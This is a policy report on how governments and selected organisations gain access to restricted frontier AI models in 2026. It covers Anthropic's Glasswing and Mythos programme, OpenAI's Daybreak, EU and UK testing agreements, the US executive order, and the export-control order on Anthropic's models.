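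Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the company's programme of the same name for selected users. The 12 launch members it lists are all American and include Anthropic itself. The others are four large technology companies (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft), three makers of chips or network equipment (Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia), two sellers of security products (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

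The early users were mostly American and included government agencies and several banks, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. On 2 June Anthropic announced it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water, health care and communications. It didn't name them or say how many were outside the United States. It chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

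| | OpenAI's Daybreak, after the release of GPT-6.2 | Anthropic's Project Glasswing, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Vetted organisations, and individuals for the lower tier | Organisations whose software many other people depend on |
| How they join | They apply | Anthropic selects them |
| What they receive | Public models with fewer refusals; in the higher tier, specialised hacking models too | A model that the public can't use |

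OpenAI's system can reach small security firms and people working alone, but the company has to check many more applicants. Anthropic could look closely at 50 organisations, but left out nearly everyone else who needed help. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Axios pointed out that security firms used to compete mostly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on which models they may use.

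The two programmes have since become more alike. Security teams can now apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos 5.2, and life scientists can apply through a separate programme. Fable 5.2, which is public, is the same model with more safeguards.

### European requests for Mythos

Within days, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK Treasury and the NCSC began urgent discussions about the risk to banks, according to Stephenson Harwood, while AISI tested the model.

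The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited five months for access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, asking for ENISA to get access. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a public hearing, citing short notice. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own new model. IAPP reported that George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led OpenAI's side of the talks, said the company had also begun contacting member states.

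Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and invited it to arrange access for ENISA, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU body to join Glasswing. The two sides still had to agree on terms. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cited a source who said the priority was a framework for using the model securely. Heise, relaying the Financial Times, reported that the talks also covered how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos.

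If ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, used Mythos under Anthropic's current default 30-day storage rule, an American company would hold a record of which European systems the agency had examined and what weaknesses it had found. Anthropic is developing a way to run its monitoring on data that stays in the customer's own systems, which might make talks about access easier.

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. According to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, the agency had already received GPT-5.6-Cyber, and it also had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only a week earlier. The American export order on Mythos 5 lasted only 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, so it can't by itself explain a delay of more than three months. The negotiations probably took up much of that time.

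ENISA didn't get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which safeguards were on the version ENISA received. If Anthropic left most of them on, the tests may reveal little about what the model can do without them. The Commission had been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on the most capable models since 2 August, and had said it would seek access if necessary. It credited the agency's access to "constructive collaboration" and didn't say whether pressure had helped.

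### GPT-5.6 and the "Gold Eagle" clearinghouse

Until June 2026 the American companies largely chose their own users. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and ruled out any mandatory licence. About three weeks later, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6: the Office of the National Cyber Director and the office that advises the president on science and technology.

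OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. According to Quartz (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. The company had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It said this arrangement should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders and from partners abroad. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that limits on access put the country's AI strategy at risk, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

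On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. It gathers findings from government and industry, decides which flaws are most urgent and coordinates repairs, but mostly leaves companies to decide whether to fix them. The participants include the Treasury, the Defense Department and CISA, the American cyber defence agency. The administration hadn't said who would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The missing detail on data protection is worrying, because a central list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to any attacker.

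Three days later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported a much larger role for Gold Eagle. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was dictating which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. One source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving recipients. CNBC also cited one person as saying that future launches would need explicit government approval of each partner, which left the future of Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, saying that companies took part in testing and meetings voluntarily and that decisions about when and how widely to release a model "rest entirely with the companies".

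The text of the order supported the official. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully create a licensing system without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival's models off the market, which gave it a strong reason to agree. The Center for American Progress, a think tank sharply critical of Trump, therefore argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the arrangement works as a licensing system.

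The GPT-5.6 launch fits CNBC's account well, but later evidence is mixed. When OpenAI expanded Daybreak in August, it described checking applicants itself and didn't mention government approval, nor did it do so in its later rules. But SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic was expanding Glasswing "alongside US government partners". The White House probably influences who gets the most capable models first, but there is little sign that it approves every user of every restricted version.

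The White House has kept its framework for reviewing models secret, and only the companies that take part would know its details, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that in mid-October it was still unclear whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A company may therefore not be free to agree if a British or European agency asks it for early access.

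### Whether restricted access helps defenders

Restricted access is useful if the chosen defenders repair flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit. Anthropic said on 2 June that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. It has also used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in open-source software. Its published figures, reproduced by the software security project Openwall (2026), show that by 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew that the projects had fixed 97 of them.

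Anthropic later counted 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the people who maintain each project. It had sent 3,225 of those directly, with a warning that they might include false alarms.

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. For each flaw it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This lets Anthropic prove later that it had already found the flaw, without revealing it to attackers in the meantime.

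Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, across 113 software projects. VulnCheck doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the findings were real, because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. Five findings reported in curl, a widely used program, had yielded one confirmed vulnerability.

These doubts are reasonable, but they don't refute Anthropic's figure. A duplicate can be a real flaw that somebody else reported first, and curl is a single project. But Anthropic's 94% covers only the one-sixth of possible flaws that outside firms had reviewed, so it is weak evidence about the rest.

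The count of fixes is also a poor measure of the programme's benefits, for several reasons:

- **The ledger can lag behind the repairs.** In June it showed 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had already claimed 88 public advisories, as VulnCheck noticed.
- **An unfixed entry may be recent or mistaken.** It doesn't show that a maintainer has ignored a real danger.
- **A fix may not have reached users.** Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the project has a patch, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*.
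- **Much of the partners' work is missing.** Anthropic's published counts cover its own reports to open-source projects, so they leave out flaws that a company such as Microsoft finds and repairs in its own products.

Even a complete count of repairs wouldn't show how many attacks they had prevented, since nobody knows which flaws criminals would have found. It also wouldn't show that defenders needed a secret model. CyberScoop reported in June that Claude Security, which then ran on Anthropic's public Opus 4.8 model, had helped to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is more than ten times the number of fixes that VulnCheck found in the ledger. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a company repairing its own code can move faster than one reporting flaws to volunteers, and the flaws may have been easier to find. Still, it suggests that the shortage is of people to make repairs.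 Anthropic says that checking, reporting and patching flaws are now the bottleneck, and some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly.

The head start was also short. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, while producing about a third as much text. Anyone could use GPT-5.6 from 9 July, 93 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI's safeguards still hindered attackers, so the danger didn't arrive all at once. But Glasswing's partners had only three months with a model that nobody else could match, and after five months the ledger listed only 202 fixes. Anthropic has begun to put more money into repairs, with grants for open-source projects to patch known flaws and build repair processes that other projects can reuse.

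## Agreements that let governments test unreleased models

Anthropic and OpenAI built Glasswing and Daybreak mainly for people who repair software. Government testers usually need access earlier, before the developer releases the model. Outside the European Union, they mostly depend on two kinds of voluntary agreement. Governments agree with each other on how their institutes will cooperate, and each institute agrees separately with the developers, who hold the models. The American and British institutes need both kinds to test an unreleased model together.

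### The UK-US memorandum of April 2024

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and British Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan signed the memorandum on 1 April 2024. The next day the British government published a summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), which lists five things the two institutes intend to do.

They intend to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including the methods, computer systems and procedures behind the tests. Without one, two teams that use different techniques to draw out a model's abilities can give the same model different scores, and neither can rely on the other's work.

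The two institutes also intend to carry out at least one joint test "on a publicly accessible model". This is a modest promise, since either institute could have tested such a model without permission. But the governments could hardly have promised each other access to private companies' models, and the US institute didn't announce its first access agreements with developers until that August. By November the institutes had gone further than the memorandum required by jointly testing a Claude model before Anthropic released it.

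The next two items are joint technical research and staff exchanges. The research is meant to improve scientific knowledge of frontier models and bring the two countries' policies closer together. The institutes agreed only to "explore" exchanges and set no number or date. Exchanges could still be valuable, because much of the skill of elicitation is hard to write down.

Finally, the institutes intend to share information across all their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The reference to contracts matters most for unreleased models, because if a developer gives one institute a model under a contract that forbids disclosure, the memorandum doesn't override that contract. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, promised that the countries would share "vital information" about models'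 capabilities and risks, but left out this limit. Donelan included it when she described the agreement to Parliament two weeks later (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024).

The memorandum appears to be a political commitment, though the summary doesn't specify its legal force. The partners "intend" to do everything listed, whereas British officials normally use "shall" in treaties. The summary also contains no penalty, dispute procedure or end date. Either government could probably stop cooperating without breaking any law.

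The partnership has nevertheless outlasted changes of government in both countries. In September 2025, under President Trump, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* reported that the two institutes were still working together on how to measure AI models and understand the most advanced ones.

### The international network

Britain and the United States also promised to seek similar partnerships with other countries. In November 2024 their institutes met in San Francisco with counterparts from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Commission, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members compare test methods and run joint exercises. In the first exercise they used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which didn't require the developer's permission because anyone could download its weights. In December 2025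 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

The network helps make tests comparable across languages and laboratories, but membership gives an institute no right of access to unreleased models. Several members have also made bilateral agreements. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes one under which Britain and Australia aim to share information about new capabilities and good testing practice. Australia was still setting up its institute when it published the overview in May 2026. A country in that position gains a good deal from British advice, but it still has to ask developers for access to their models.

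### American agreements with developers

The US institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. Each agreement set terms for the institute's access to the company's major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing their risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies "in close collaboration with" its British partner. This plan connected the two kinds of agreement, because the British partner could hardly advise on an American model without access to it or to the American results. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the agreements as not legally binding.

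By 5 May 2026 the institute, now called CAISI, had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities. That day it announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, the agreements allow CAISI to test models in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part. Feedback comes through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of AI and national security experts from several agencies.

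Unlike the 2024 announcement, this one didn't mention the British institute. The two institutes tested a Chinese model together in July, so the omission doesn't mean the partnership had ended. But classified testing probably makes sharing harder, because British staff may need American approval to see the results even if the developer has no objection.

On 11 May, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had removed the announcement. The link first led to an error page and then to CAISI's website.

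### British agreements with developers

The British government signed a memorandum with each of three developers in 2025. All three also cover subjects such as public services and economic growth, and AISI's work takes up only a small part of each. The promises about testing differ considerably:

- Anthropic agreed in February to continue its research with AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, according to the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). The text doesn't mention access to models.
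- OpenAI agreed in July to work with the government on the same subjects. This "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI, according to the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025).
- Google DeepMind went furthest, in December, when it agreed to give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) runs for 36 months, so it should last until about December 2028.

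Google DeepMind and AISI also signed a research memorandum, under which they share data and ideas and publish together. One of its first subjects is how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, according to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.

The memoranda's wording doesn't reliably show what access AISI receives. AISI tested an unreleased Anthropic model in 2024, before Anthropic signed a memorandum that doesn't mention access. All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, but they don't affect any binding agreements. AISI and a developer could therefore have a stricter contract, for instance on confidentiality, that the public can't see.

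Without such a contract, AISI can't insist on access. In September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get either company's new models, although the interruption was short. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of a legal power to obtain models among ten gaps in British AI policy in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

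The government has given mixed signals about filling that gap. In October it proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), which described the powers as very broad. In early December, however, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He warned that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The two positions are compatible if ministers want the power to test models when they see a need, without requiring tests of every model.

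Reynolds has a point, because an American company that disliked a British law could release its models late in Britain or not at all, and AISI might then see less than it does now. But a company can withdraw voluntary access with less warning and without having to explain itself to a court. A reserve power would at least give ministers something to bargain with, though it would be hard to enforce against a company that keeps its models and staff in California.

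### Timing, confidentiality and passing on results

The published texts leave out much of what a foreign partner would want to know. CAISI's announcements promise access before release but don't specify how many days before, and Google DeepMind's "priority" access has no date either. Getting a model three days before launch counts as early access, but testers may have no time to run long tests or help the developer act on what they find.

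The public also can't tell from the announcements and memoranda how long an institute may keep a model's answers, which other agencies may read them, or whether the developer can object to a published report. Google DeepMind's memorandum has a clause on data, but it concerns privacy law and personal information.

Whether one institute may pass a developer's results to the other probably depends on its terms with that developer, since the 2024 memorandum makes sharing subject to contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to particular pieces of joint work. In September 2025, NIST reported that CAISI had found security problems in both companies' systems in evaluations it completed with AISI, and both companies then publicly described the resulting improvements. This is some evidence that they permit sharing, but it doesn't establish that either institute may forward whatever it finds.

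A developer can give both institutes access directly, so that neither has to pass the company's material to the other. This works well when both want to run the same test, but less well when one finds something unexpected that the other doesn't know to look for.

### Early access under the US executive order

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 gives a clearer timetable for voluntary access. The administration cut the review period from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30 before Trump signed the order, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

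The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out a process that starts with classified tests of a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive networks, uses the tests to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for that decision while still working on the model. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who also get the model early.

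The 30 days come before the planned release to those partners, not before the public release, so the US government sees the model first. AISI comes second if it counts as a trusted partner. Otherwise the order gives it no role, although it doesn't forbid a developer from dealing with AISI separately. Under the order, the partners' purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, which fits a power company better than a foreign testing institute.

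The order also moves responsibility away from CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work, while CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, has only a consulting role. CAISI, the British institute's usual partner, may therefore have little say over who sees a covered model.

The order requires protection for confidential information and intellectual property, precautions against dishonest insiders, and limits on use and disclosure. The detailed rules are in a secret framework. People briefed on it told Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that it covers only closed models and does not clearly define which capabilities or security risks bring a model under it. During the review, only a limited number of employees may use the model, in a high-security environment with detailed access logs. The government may therefore hold copies of some models itself, which would be a much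 larger concession by a developer than answering testers' requests from its own machines.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to release. The results then apply to the actual product, but companies have less time to fix whatever the testers find.

In August it was unclear whether foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners. The EU declined to comment, and Britain didn't respond, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

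The order does not require developers to join the scheme, though those that stay out may face the same pressure to cooperate that OpenAI faced over GPT-5.6. In late September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed another voluntary agreement, which includes independent audits and protection against unintended access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

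### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act's duties also apply to foreign developers. The strictest duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses this risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, which can be well before release.

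Under Articles 53 and 55, the developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. If the Office asks, the developer must supply technical documents and its test results.

In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice that explains how to meet these duties. Signing is optional, but it gives a developer a way to demonstrate compliance (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show the Office that it does.

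A signatory sends the AI Office two main documents. The first is its safety framework, which sets out how the company will identify and control severe risks. This is due within five working days of the company confirming the framework. The second is a report on each new model, due by the time the model goes on the EU market. It covers the test results, with samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the company's reasons for thinking the remaining risk is acceptable. The company can send the full report up to 15 working days late if it supplies an interim one and the Office accepts that it is acting in good faith.

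Under the Code, independent evaluators should also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find anyone qualified. The first report of a serious incident is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of incident. The deadline is 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 days for a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights.

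These duties give the AI Office a strong claim to documents but a weaker one to early testing. Unlike CAISI, it gets a report rather than the model, normally around the day of release. The Code also lets a company remove passages from the report where national security law requires it. If American agencies classified their tests of an American model, the developer might have to leave out those results.

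Article 78 of the Act requires officials and outside experts to keep trade secrets and other confidential information private, request only what they strictly need, store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. The published British and American texts contain no rule this explicit. But AISI isn't a regulator, so the Commission might not be able to send it material under this rule.

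Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, but the Office must first consult a board of member states. It can do this if the developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It may ask for access to the model, including the source code, through the developer's machines or by other technical means. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

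The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. During the year before, the AI Office had promised to help signatories acting in good faith rather than treat every shortfall as a breach. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models already on the market before August 2025 comply. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 doesn't show how the powers would work against a company that refused access.

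### Developers' own promises to inform governments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies also agreed to publish how they manage severe risks. Where publishing details would increase the danger or reveal sensitive commercial information, they would share them with trusted bodies, including "their respective home governments", as appropriate. Most of the leading companies are based in the United States, so the promise gives Britain and the EU little additional information.

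The companies were similarly cautious in their own frameworks. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic undertook to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection. Google DeepMind set a higher threshold in its February 2025 framework, where it aimed to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. That information might include test results, subject to confidentiality.

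Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would score 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

Promises to inform governments fit best under risk governance, where the median score was 20% and the best practices combined would score 75%. That category also covers matters such as internal audit, board oversight and who makes decisions, so the 20% doesn't specifically measure openness with governments. More relevantly, most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important actions, so an official reading such a framework can't predict when the company will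 inform the government. Some companies also weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification.

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, but a company may do more than it promises, as Anthropic did with AISI, or less. The scoring also involved judgement, and companies can revise their frameworks at any time.

Legislators have begun to make some of these promises enforceable. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because vague promises are hard to break.

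### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who is bound | What is shared | Who may pass it on | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK-US memorandum, 2024 | Probably nobody in law | Methods, research and information | Either institute, within laws and contracts | No published penalty |
| International network, 2024 | No developer | Test methods and joint exercises | Members, for their own work | No right to a model |
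| US institute's agreements with developers, 2024 and 2026 | Companies that agree | Models before and after release | Terms not public | No published penalty |
| British memoranda with developers, 2025 | Nobody in law | Research and information; priority access from Google DeepMind | Not specified | No legal penalty |
| US executive order, 2026 | No developer; access is voluntary | Covered models, for up to 30 days before partners get them | Detailed rules are secret | No penalty in the order |
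| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers offering models in the EU; the Code binds only signatories | Documents and incident reports; the model on request | The Commission, to foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Developers' own frameworks | The company, mostly by its own choice | Warnings and perhaps test results | The developer decides | Damage to reputation; possible fines in California |

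## Clearing foreign access with the US government

The US government can intervene even when a developer has agreed to let AISI test a model, and it did so twice in 2026. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to two models, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. In September the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them.

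The June order relied on export control law, which requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign recipients. The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which cover products with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Lawyers disagree about how far these rules apply to an AI model that people use over the internet.

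### Whether a model is a controlled item

The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use another product. A model's weights fit this scheme best because they are the actual technology, as Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of some closed models to the list of controlled products. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and hasn't enforced it.

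The June 2026 order applied to two whole models. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but the law firm notes that this wording dates back to at least 1996, long before AI of this kind.

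Commerce can also restrict a product that isn't on the list by having BIS send a company an is-informed letter, which tells it privately that a specified export needs a licence, with immediate effect. Commerce has regularly used such letters to stop American firms from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, often before announcing a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. But a letter can only restrict what the regulations already cover, so it doesn't settle whether they cover a model.

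Rozenshtein also raised the possibility that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. If an answer contains the information needed to build a controlled hacking tool, a developer that sends it abroad may be exporting that technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the June letter named the models, not their answers, and didn't identify any controlled product that the answers would help to build. An order limited to dangerous answers would probably have had a firmer legal basis, but it would have depended on filters to recognise those answers, and the government didn't trust Anthropic's.

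### Whether remote use is an export

AISI's staff in London usually send requests to the developer's machines and read the answers, so their access depends mainly on whether this exchange counts as an export from the United States. BIS had already considered similar services in three advisory opinions on cloud computing, the business of renting out computers and programs over the internet. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises them:

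- In 2009 BIS advised that a company renting out computing power isn't the exporter when a customer uses it to produce data and sends the data abroad.
- In 2011 it added that the company needs no licence for its own foreign IT staff, even if they have access to controlled data on its machines.
- In 2014 it advised that letting people run a program online isn't an export of the program, as long as they don't download it.

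The 2014 opinion is closest to AISI's situation, because a tester who questions a model runs a program online and never receives a copy. Mayer Brown notes that the industry has relied widely on all three opinions and that they remain on the BIS website. But each one answers a question about particular facts, and BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules.

On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS require a licence when a foreign person uses a controlled product over a network, if the Commerce Secretary decides that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Its sponsors are mainly concerned about Chinese companies that rent American AI chips online. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate's version, said BIS currently "has no authority to require a license" in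 such cases.

Critics of the June order treat the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power it used. This is good evidence but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. The bill was still pending at the end of June.

The Senate and House versions of the bill would affect AISI very differently. The Senate version covers only rented computing infrastructure, and only users connected with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. That version wouldn't affect British testers. The House version appears to cover online software, including AI models, and foreigners from any country. If it became law, Commerce would clearly have the power to require a licence before AISI sent any questions to an American model.

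Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to defend its position by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model a vast number of questions and trains another model on the answers. A foreign user can gain some of the model's capabilities this way without ever receiving its weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But ordinary software poses a similar problem, and the regulations already address it. Sharing a program's source code, the instructions that programmers write, with a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but sharing the object code, the version that the computer runs, doesn't, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source. It is hard to see why distillation should be treated more strictly. Limiting how many questions each customer may ask would also address the danger more directly than banning foreigners.

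The administration's case would have looked even weaker if it had relied instead on the sanctions powers that the Treasury already uses to keep some cloud services from Russia. The sanctions law bars controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify.

### Foreign persons and deemed exports

Under the regulations, a foreign person is anyone who isn't a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. Companies that aren't organised in the United States are also foreign persons, as are foreign governments and their agencies. AISI is therefore a foreign person, even if some of its staff are American. A British engineer at a Californian laboratory is a foreign person if she is on a work visa, but not if she has permanent residence.

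The deemed-export rule applies to that colleague. If an American company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The company normally needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same material to that country. A British employee can therefore often see material that a Chinese employee can't. The June letter removed this distinction by requiring a licence for every destination.

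A release also has to reveal something. BIS explained in 2016 that neither a brief look at an item nor the mere possibility of access is necessarily a release. An employee who works directly with the weights probably does receive controlled technology. A visiting tester who types questions in a San Francisco office sees no weights, architecture or code, so Harvard Law Review says calling this a release is "a considerable stretch". If it isn't a release, Commerce had no power to block foreigners inside the United States from using the models. If the tester is in London, there is a separate question of whether anything left the United States.

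### What the research exclusion covers

The regulations don't apply to software that its developer has published without restrictions, so export law doesn't stop AISI from downloading an open-weight American model. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed this exemption for its models by arguing that they were already in wide use. The claim would have been stronger for Fable 5, which was on sale to the public, than for Mythos 5, which only selected users could access. But it would have been weak for both, because customers couldn't download either model.

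The exclusion for fundamental research, in section 734.8 of the regulations, covers technology and software that arise from research in science, engineering or mathematics, provided the researchers intend to publish and haven't accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A company that supplied confidential information may still check a draft to make sure the researchers haven't disclosed it by accident.

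The exclusion covers the results of research but not the controlled technology that goes into it. Suppose a professor in Boston studies an unreleased model with a British doctoral student on a visa. They can discuss publishable findings freely, but the exclusion doesn't cover giving the student access to the weights. If the professor promises the developer to keep the most dangerous findings secret, those findings lose the exclusion, and sharing them with the student may require a licence. The rule therefore makes partial release harder, because export law is more likely to apply to the findings that researchers withhold.

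### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after announcing Fable 5. Until further notice, the company had to apply for a licence before it exported or transferred Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination or any foreign person, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

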